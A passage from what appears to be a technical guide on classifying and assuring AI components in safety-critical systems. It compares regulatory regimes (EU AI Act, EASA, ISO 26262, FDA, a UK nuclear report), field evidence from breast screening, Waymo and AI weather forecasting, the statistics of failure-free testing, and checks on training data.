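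The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, so the draft quotes the older definition. This makes little difference, because the Omnibus adopts much the same reading of a safety function. The general part of the package, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

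### Duties and dates

The three risks matter most once a system is classed as high-risk. The European Union describes the high-risk requirements as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, and lack of transparency. Training, validation and test data have to meet quality criteria. If two suppliers offer obstacle detectors for the same job and one trained its network on badly labelled pictures, both products are in the same class, but that supplier will struggle to show compliance.

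These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Article 6(1). The EU postponed them mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready.

Older designs also have a grace period. If the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, the supplier can keep selling that type without new duties until its design changes significantly. It isn't clear how this applies to retraining, which changes a network's weights but not its architecture, though a supplier would struggle to argue that the retrained network is the same design. An assessor should at least ask for the supplier's reasoning.

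The duties also depend on which section of Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply directly. A safety component in a Section B product, such as a train, car or aircraft, is still high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements apply to it only when the EU writes matching ones into the law for that sector. The articles that require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account in sector rules have applied since 27 July 2026.

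The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation contains one of the exceptions mentioned above, in which the technology itself can trigger stricter treatment. It requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a network with frozen weights, since its behaviour evolved during training but no longer evolves in service.

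### The two invented systems under the Act

The hypothetical railway obstacle detector is easy to classify. It brakes the train to prevent collisions, and the European Commission gives an AI system that prevents train collisions as an example of a safety function. The detector is high-risk if railway law requires a third party to assess the equipment it belongs to, as is normal for train control systems. Most of the detailed duties will then come from railway law.

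The invented maintenance assistant is harder to classify. A nuclear plant isn't the kind of product Annex I covers, so Annex III, which includes safety components used in the supply of electricity, is more likely to apply. The supplier could describe the assistant as a reading aid, which sounds like user assistance, but the Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting a need for maintenance where neglect could cause physical harm. If the supplier promises in its brochure that the assistant will find overdue valve tests, the intended purpose looks more like a safety function.

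Even without such a promise, the failure test still applies, because a false valve-test report could endanger people. However, a recital of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that *directly* protect the infrastructure or people, and the assistant's output passes through at least one human decision before it can do that. The supplier could also use an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. It would have to document why the exemption applies before the product goes on the market, and the authorities can ask to see that documentation.

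High-risk is the safer working assumption if staff rely on the summaries when deciding whether to return safety equipment to service. The exemption is more plausible if they always check the original record. The assistant's role under the ISO/IEC scheme, modest or serious, also depended on whether staff make this check, so an assessor only has to establish it once.

### Aviation: how much authority the crew keeps

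The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine learning applications by how they share work with people, and the level rises as authority moves from the crew to the machine. At Level 1, the system assists a human by presenting information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At Level 2, the human and the system work as a team, and the system can carry out decisions under human supervision. At Level 3, the system decides and acts with little or no supervision.

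If the hypothetical detector outlined the runway on a pilot's display, it would be at Level 1A. If it also braked the aircraft by itself, it would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely the crew supervised it.

Aviation engineers also assign a development assurance level, from E up to A, according to the worst effect of a failure. A function whose failure could be catastrophic normally gets level A. A system can rank low on one scale and high on the other. For example, a system that only informs the pilot has a low AI level, but its assurance level may be high because a false altitude on a display can cause a crash.

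EASA includes data quality and explainability among the objectives that an applicant must meet. They do not affect the AI level or the assurance level, but EASA expects more of them as those levels rise. It accepts that engineers may never be able to explain some networks fully and asks for extra risk mitigation in those cases. Its guidance mainly covers supervised and unsupervised learning, so it fits a CNN better than a large language model.

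EASA's guidance leaves much of the engineering process to ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE. Its first issue is meant for models that developers train before deployment and then freeze. The drafting has taken years, and a draft can't support a certificate, so an applicant who wants to rely on the standard should check that EUROCAE and SAE have published it and that EASA accepts that edition as a means of compliance. The Omnibus doesn't supply this engineering process, because EU law only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

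### Road vehicles: severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from the standard ISO 26262, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. For each hazardous event, engineers rate the severity of the injuries from S1 to S3, the exposure to the driving situation from E1 to E4, and the controllability by the people involved from C1 to C3. A higher C means fewer people could avoid the harm. Adding the three digits gives the same result as the standard's table, where 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

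A hypothetical car brakes hard on a motorway because its CNN has detected an obstacle that isn't there. The engineers might rate a collision from behind as S3, motorway driving as E4, and the chance of avoiding the collision as C3. The sum is 10, so the goal of preventing false braking is rated ASIL D. For the same fault in a slow campus shuttle, they might choose S2, E4 and C2, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B.

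None of the three ratings depends on how often the CNN hallucinates. This is deliberate, because engineers use the ASIL to set the level of rigour before they know how good the design is. If a good test result could lower the ASIL, a developer could use that result to justify less testing.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It keeps the ASIL that engineers derived for the vehicle function and covers what they must do to support it, including how they specify and check the data. A network that is too opaque to analyse therefore keeps the same ASIL but may fail to meet it.

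### Medical devices: where opacity can change the class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices in Class I, II or III according to the controls needed for reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective. General controls, such as registration and quality rules, are enough for Class I. Class II adds special controls for the type of device, and Class III usually requires premarket approval. The class depends mostly on the intended use. For example, Class II includes software that flags suspicious scans for priority reading.

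A new device's technology can affect its class. Most Class II devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a new design raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the device cannot use that route and is in Class III by default unless the FDA agrees to a lower class. A generative model that writes a report might well raise different questions from an older program that only measured a shadow, partly because the model can invent findings.

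Opacity affects classification more directly. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. An opaque program that gives only a recommendation cannot meet this condition. It might meet the condition if it also quotes the passages in the patient's record that support its advice, even though nobody can explain its weights. Quoting a basis that the clinician can check is easier than explaining the network's internal reasoning.

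This exclusion never covers software that analyses medical images. A CNN that reads X-rays is therefore a device no matter how well its developers explain it, but a language model that suggests treatments from a patient's notes might qualify for the exclusion.

The FDA also has a procedure for retraining, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan for an X-ray reader might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed test set. The plan does not change the device's class. Because the effects of retraining are hard to predict, it helps to choose the tests before anyone sees the results.

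### The March 2026 report for the UK nuclear regulator

UK nuclear sites already grade safety functions and the equipment that performs them by their importance to safety. In their March 2026 report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, NCC Group add a scale for the AI itself, based on autonomy:

| Level | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Information | Provide information, with no suggested action |
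| Advice | Suggest actions that a person must actively accept |
| Limited control | Take simple actions within a narrow scope, with some human oversight |
| Full autonomy | Plan and carry out complex sequences that affect several systems |

These levels indicate how hard it will be to justify a system, but they carry no legal duties. NCC Group recommend developing assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy.

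AI systems count as giving advice, rather than information, sooner than many suppliers would expect. NCC Group class both predictive maintenance AI and object detection that highlights a person on a security feed as advice. The invented assistant provides information when it summarises a valve's test history. If it adds that the valve needs replacing, it gives advice, and staff then have to judge its reasons as well as its facts. Even at the information level, NCC Group consider a summary much harder to justify than a search tool that retrieves the original document. A summary can omit the one critical entry, and nothing on the page would alert the reader.

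They also note that a plant may adopt AI so that it can employ less skilled, cheaper staff. That would weaken the human check on which the low autonomy level depends, because the plant could no longer count on an engineer's experience to protect against the assistant's false summaries.

Opacity and missing specifications don't raise the autonomy level, but they affect whether the plant can use the system. According to NCC Group, the opacity of a trained model undermines any claim that engineers have identified every hazard. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software, so the justification must rest mainly on the wider system. The operator can argue that AI failures are tolerable, that other parts of the system prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. In each case, the operator must show that the risk is as low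 as reasonably practicable.

Under this last requirement, an operator who caps the AI's output so that every possible value is safe also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative. The cap alone doesn't show this, because a random number generator behind the same cap would be just as safe.

### General-purpose models: classes that follow capability

The rules so far classify a component in a particular use. For general-purpose models, such as the language model underneath the invented assistant, the EU has a separate class that depends on capability and reach. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Engineers estimate this figure as roughly

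6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10¹¹⁺¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The additional text might well make the model more accurate, yet it would move the model into the stricter class. This makes sense for a measure of capability, but the class therefore doesn't indicate how often the model fabricates.

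The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria that include the quality or size of its training data. Better data are a reason for stricter treatment because they suggest a more capable model, whereas a safety assessor would expect better data to support a less strict class.

The developers' own thresholds work similarly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open unprecedented ones. Neither company has a threshold for hallucination. If anything, hallucination makes a model less likely to cross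 these thresholds, because invented steps in a weapon recipe make the model less useful to an attacker.

A model's result on such a scale, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence of whether it is safe for summarising maintenance records. A capability level doesn't measure reliability, so a supplier can't use it as proof that a model is reliable.

### Is hallucination a systemic risk?

Some critics argue that the EU's systemic-risk categories leave hallucination out. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, but small, weak models also hallucinate, often more than large ones. The Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.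 Hallucination isn't among them, even though one popular model could supply the same falsehood to thousands of hospitals and companies.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal analysis of how regulators respond to hallucination, gives some support to this concern. It argues that regulators concentrate on factual accuracy and miss effects on trust, personal autonomy and society. Its examples include a chatbot that told an Air Canada customer he could claim a discount after his flight, and ChatGPT's invented story that a Norwegian user had murdered his children. Both cases are serious, but they involve harm to individuals and don't show that hallucination causes harm on the scale that the systemic-risk rules require.

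The stronger part of their case is the "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system can do more harm because people stop checking it. In an invented example, an assistant fabricates 50 of every 1,000 statements, and wary staff check every statement and catch 48 of the fabrications, so 2 get through. An improved version fabricates only 10, but staff trust it more and check only half of its statements, so about 5 get through. Li and colleagues argue this mostly from concepts, which does not settle how often it happens in practice. But it is a good reason not to lower a component's class just because a new version is more accurate.

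Their definition of hallucination is also very wide, including flattery, oversimplification and answers that get worse when a prompt contains typing errors. A regulator could hardly set one threshold for all of these. For a maintenance summary, the most important kind of hallucination is information that the record doesn't contain.

The critics are only partly right about the final Code. Hallucination has no category of its own, but the four named risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model propensities they must consider when doing this, and so treats hallucination as a possible source of systemic risk.

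This leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The Code is voluntary, and a signatory that finds no route from hallucination to large-scale harm has no duty under it to set a limit for hallucination. But adding a fifth category would help less than the critics hope. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot measure how often the model will invent a valve test at one plant, because it has neither the plant's records nor its staff. Whoever builds or uses the assistant has to measure that, and the rules for high-risk systems and nuclear sites are better suited to enforcing this.

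### One image detector and one language assistant across the regimes

For this comparison, both invented systems move into each sector and do a similar job there. The classes are provisional.

| Regime | CNN image detector | Language-model assistant | Role of hallucination, opacity and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Brakes a train: high-risk, with most duties set through railway law | Summarises plant records: high-risk if it counts as a safety component, which is arguable | Mostly duties; dangerous false outputs count in the failure test |
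| EASA | Outlines a runway: Level 1A. Brakes the aircraft: Level 2 or 3 | Summarises aircraft records: Level 1A, or 1B if it supports a decision | Duties only |
| ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Brakes a car: up to ASIL D | Summarises workshop records: no ASIL, because it is not part of the vehicle | Duties only |
| FDA | Flags urgent X-rays: a device, typically Class II | Suggests treatment from patient notes: may not be a device if clinicians can review the basis | Opacity can decide whether it is a device; new safety questions can raise the class |
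| NCC Group's nuclear scale | Highlights a person on a camera feed: advice. Stops a crane: limited control | Summarises records: information. Recommends repairs: advice | No effect on the level, but a large one on whether the use is justifiable |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Not a general-purpose model | The underlying model poses systemic risk if it passes the compute threshold or the Commission designates it | Better data can favour designation; hallucination is a possible source of risk |
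| Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds | Outside their scope | The underlying model's level depends on dangerous capabilities | No threshold for any of the three |

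## Deciding how far the record of use counts as proof

Once a component has a provisional class, the assessor has to judge how much evidence for it already exists. Suppliers often start with history: convolutional networks have read images for more than a decade, so the technology is "proven". That word can mean three different things:

- The architecture works: networks of this type have done well on many tasks.
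- The application works: a particular model does a particular job well in the field.
- The version is proven in use: documented operation of the same item under comparable conditions shows that it is reliable enough.

Only the claim about the version is a formal safety claim. IEC 61508 ties it to a specific configuration, which for a network means one set of weights on one kind of hardware. The claim about the architecture is the easiest to support and the least useful, because a CNN trained on badly labelled pictures has the same architecture as one trained on well-labelled ones.

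The developer of the hypothetical obstacle detector can't rely on a similar product's record of use either. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. The best field evidence comes from other industries.

### Breast screening: a randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden gives unusually strong support for one application, mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

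The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. This is a good measure because it includes misses that nobody noticed at the time. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just below that threshold. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

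Other results were clearer. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly tested negative. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial measured radiologists and software together and provides little evidence about the software alone. Its standard of success was also relative. AI-supported screening missed 19.5% of cancers, which is an improvement for a screening programme, but a similar failure rate in a train's braking system would be disastrous.

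### Driverless taxis: crash rates against human drivers

Driverless cars are closer to the invented detector, because they also have to notice people and stop. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

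That last figure rests on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. For a count of 3, the standard 95% interval for rare events gives a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below 58, so the conclusion holds despite the small count.

The evidence for Waymo's safety is weaker when the comparison is with professional drivers. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans, discussed in the newsletter Changing Lanes, puts Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One crash accounts for a third of the statistical case. If that means three crashes in all, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the data can't show which group is safer. The comparison is still a fair one to raise, because professional drivers may be a better benchmark for a taxi than the average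 motorist.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, provides independent support. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

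Waymo acknowledges that these statistics cover too few miles to judge fatalities and no cities with appreciable snow. It also discloses that the comparison excludes freeways, and that it pools many software releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Waymo decides whether a release is "safe enough" in a separate safety case before deployment.

A supplier also can't turn "82% fewer injuries" into an integrity level, because that figure compares Waymo with human drivers, while a SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, a million miles takes 50,000 hours, so Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly worse than the highest rate SIL 1 allows. This isn't Waymo's rate of dangerous failures, since other road users caused some of the crashes.

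### Weather forecasting: a record that is checked every day

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a forecasting system called AIFS operationally since February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *AIFS*. A graph network transfers weather data from a global grid to a coarser set of nodes, a transformer processes the data, and another graph network transfers the result back to the grid. Each pass moves the forecast six hours ahead and supplies the input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. According to ECMWF, AIFS outperforms physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%.

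Forecasting produces an excellent record because every forecast can be checked within days against observations from thousands of places, while the detector meets only one obstacle in 10,000 hours. But forecast scores are averages over mostly ordinary weather, so a model can score well and still underestimate a rare storm. AIFS also takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system, so its record doesn't show that it could work without such a system. Forecasters have hours to compare two models, but when a train approaches an obstacle there are only seconds to respond.

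These three cases are strong evidence that deep networks can do demanding work outside the laboratory, but none of them gives a failure rate for a different network on a train.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the developer improves the invented detector and tests the new version on n obstacles, and it finds them all. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

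(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. After 10 encounters without a miss, the assessor can rule out only miss rates above 26%. After 100, the limit is 3%.

The detector meets the railway's limit only if its miss rate is below 0.001, and showing that takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, that many encounters would take about 30 million hours of natural operation. The hazard rate in the table is the miss rate multiplied by 10⁻⁴ encounters per hour.

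| Encounters without a miss | Upper limit on miss rate | Upper limit on hazard rate, per hour | Hours of natural operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A single train running day and night would need about 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours. A fleet of 500 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 12 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

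The detector also has to be much better than the requirement to have a fair chance of passing. The present version would miss about 30 of the 3,000 obstacles. A version that misses 1 in 2,000 meets the limit, but would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, that chance rises to 74%. The developer can instead plan a test that allows one miss, which takes about 4,750 encounters. They have to choose that rule before the test, because adding encounters after each miss until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

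Staging encounters is much faster. A team that places dummies on a test track 20 times a day could finish 3,000 encounters in 150 working days. However, the formula assumes that encounters are independent and drawn from the same mix of conditions as real service. As with successive pictures of one obstacle, 3,000 repetitions of one scene provide little more evidence than a single test. Dummies may also look too much alike, and a test set often has the same gaps as the training data.

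Natural operation has a different weakness, because its record includes only the misses that somebody notices. If the railway records only collisions, it will overlook every undetected person who stepped off the track in time, and the detector will look better than it is.

### Three arguments about the limits of testing

Software engineers have long faced the problem of numbers like these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that it applies to aircraft and other life-critical systems. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with the rule above, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

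Butler and Finelli also found that two other ways of demonstrating such low failure rates take too much testing. One is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate it. The other is to run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. The calculated reliability is very high if the programs fail independently, but confirming that independence at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. The same objection applies to comparing the outputs of two networks trained on similar pictures.

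Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should expect next. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they considered someone who begins with no view about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s)

which is one half when s equals t. After 30 million hours without a miss, the railway could be about 97% confident of the next million hours, but it would have only an even chance of another 30 million. That is a less comforting description of the same data than "95% confident", and probably a better guide for a railway that intends to keep the detector for decades.

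Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Ten years later, Waymo's total has almost reached 275 million miles, and the company still does not claim a result for fatalities.

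Waymo's record weakens the pessimistic reading of that paper. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so tens of millions of miles were enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes. A railway could likewise count late detections or near misses, which are more frequent than missed obstacles. It would then have to show that fewer late detections mean fewer missed obstacles, which might not be true when a network encounters an entirely unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

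### Prior evidence, simulation and staged deployment

All three arguments apply most strongly when testing is the only evidence. An assessor usually knows something about a detector before the first test, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to use that knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. The method starts with a modest statement from the development work, such as "we are 90% confident that the miss rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000". It then assumes the least favourable of all the beliefs that fit the statement.

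For the invented detector, the least favourable belief puts 90% of the probability on a miss rate of exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% just above the permitted 0.001. Each encounter without a miss is slightly more likely under the better rate, so confidence in it grows:

odds of meeting the limit = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

The assessor wants odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, which takes about 830 encounters instead of 3,000. With an initial confidence of 80%, it takes about 1,730. With 50%, it takes about 3,270, which is more than the simple test required, so prior evidence reduces the number of encounters needed only if it is already strong.

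The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from how the developers built, trained and verified the network, including formal proofs that small changes to an input don't alter the result. They admit that turning such evidence into a number is an open problem. Careful work can make a low miss rate plausible without showing whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation with a more sceptical starting figure and see whether the verdict changes.

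Simulation can produce thousands of rare encounters in a day. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. No company could run this test on real roads. But a miss rate from a simulator applies to simulated obstacles. If the simulated fog is clearer than real fog, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The developer should stage some of the same scenes on a real track and check that the network gives the same results.

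Staged deployment builds up the record while people are still protected. The detector could first run without a connection to the brakes, with its reports logged beside the driver's actions. It might then brake trains in a depot at walking pace, and later on one fenced line. Zhao and colleagues describe starting with operational restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. But each relaxation moves the detector into conditions that its record doesn't yet cover. For example, a year without errors at 20 km/h is weak evidence that it can spot a person far enough ahead at 120 km/h.

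### When a change weakens or resets the record

The 3/n bound assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update or a new environment can break this assumption, and both are common in practice.

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Its successor, version 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7.

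The results were more mixed for the 200 interval cancers, where 23 cases rose to a score of 10 under version 2.1 and 24 fell below it. The total with that score barely changed, from 90 under version 1.7 to 89. Among the cancers found at screening, another 11 fell below 10. In the trial, two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10 and one read the rest. Under that rule, the update would have removed the second reader for 35 women with cancer and added one for 81. This is a good trade overall, but an assessor could not have learned of it from the older version's record. An assessor should ask for the cases that got worse as well as the new average.

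An update can also fail to repair the fault it was meant to fix. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses, but a school district in Austin reported another citation after the fix. A federal inquiry later examined whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

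Waymo's move onto freeways shows the effect of a new operating domain. Its cars had a very good record on city streets, but on freeways some drove into closed construction zones, a problem that more miles on city streets would not have exposed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents and a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, but California barred its cars from freeways, according to The Straits Times.

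A large fleet does not help much with faults like these, because thousands of cars with the same software collect miles quickly but share its systematic failures. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles from two hardware generations because they might slow down for a flooded road but still drive into it. Regulators estimated that all of the vehicles had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

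New hardware can make a record of use weaker proof, even if the weights stay the same. A new lens or sensor can cause a distribution shift, and a different computer may round numbers differently or take longer to send the brake command. Larsen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other makers' machines, because every mammogram came from one Siemens model.

A record of use can prove much less when a detector moves to a new line. Suppose the invented detector passes 3,000 encounters without a miss on a line where 2% of obstacles appear in fog, so that 60 of the encounters are in fog. The upper limit on its miss rate in fog is then 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%. On a new line where 20% of obstacles appear in fog, even if the detector never misses anything in clear air, the record cannot rule out an overall miss rate of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is no better than the present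 detector's.

Waymo can reasonably reply that its record has held up in a new city. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June and reported that its overall performance remained strong. By the end of that month the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles there, with 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is good evidence that the record carried over. It had no serious-injury crashes, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. But with no such crashes in 8.6 million miles, the rule of three (3 divided by the miles driven) gives a 95% upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, so the true rate could still be above the human rate in Atlanta of 0.22.

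Insurers face the same question when they price cover for a new city, and they give a record partial weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats every software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. Its model estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own record and the average across cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, Jang found that a city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Including data from other cities clearly improved the predictions. Jang also built a measure of how similar two cities are for a driverless car, but calculated that detecting its advantage would take about twelve cities.

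This kind of averaging works for setting insurance premiums, because an insurer that underestimates the risk in one city can recover the money in another. A safe year on one railway line doesn't make up for a collision on another, so a railway's assessor needs an upper limit on the risk that holds for each line separately.

For the invented detector, a cautious rule is to restart the count of encounters from zero after any retraining. The old record can still support the prior confidence in the new version, and the old test scenes can show whether anything got worse. If the camera or computer changes but the weights stay the same, the developer could replay recorded approaches through both set-ups and keep the count only if the results match in every safety-relevant case. If the detector moves to a new line, the assessor can carry over the encounters that match conditions there and ask for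 new ones where they don't. In the fog example, this means about 600 foggy encounters where the record has 60.

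## Checking the training data

After reviewing the record of use, the assessor checks the training data, which serve as an unwritten specification. If the training images show people only in daylight, the developers have in effect specified a detector for people in daylight. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that training data contain assumptions about how the system should behave, and test data contain assumptions about where it may be used. An assessor has to find these assumptions and compare them with the intended use.

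NCC Group propose three principles for justifying a dataset: it must be relevant to the application, trustworthy, and sufficient in quantity and coverage. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning is more detailed. Part 1 covers vocabulary, Part 2 quality measures, Part 3 management requirements, Part 4 process, and Part 5 governance, meaning who in the organisation is accountable for the data. The measures in Part 2 include accuracy, completeness, balance, representativeness and traceability.

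The ISO/IEC 5259 series is meant for any application, so it can't specify how many foggy pictures are enough for a railway. If a supplier claims that its data comply with the series, the assessor should ask which measures the supplier chose, what target it set for each and why, and what the results were.

### Define the operating domain

To judge whether a dataset is complete, assessors need to know what it should contain. In a case study of a driverless regional train, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions that a camera-based track detector has to withstand, including sensor noise, difficult light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden objects. NCC Group would add accident conditions and failures elsewhere in the system, such as a faulty sensor.

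A domain fails this check if it is too vague to exclude anything. Two engineers could disagree, for example, about whether "main lines in normal weather" includes drizzle at dusk. A simple test is to give both engineers the same 100 pictures and count how often they disagree about whether a picture is in the domain.

A usable domain definition for the invented obstacle detector would specify the minimum visibility in metres, the range of light levels, the top speed, the camera model and the minimum obstacle size. The definition for the invented maintenance assistant would specify the types of document, the years they cover, whether handwritten notes are allowed, and the longest record it may summarise.

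The list will still have gaps. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this and want developers to search for unlisted conditions that make the network perform worse. An assessor should ask for the results of that search as well as the written limits, and should be suspicious if the search found nothing.

### Measure coverage

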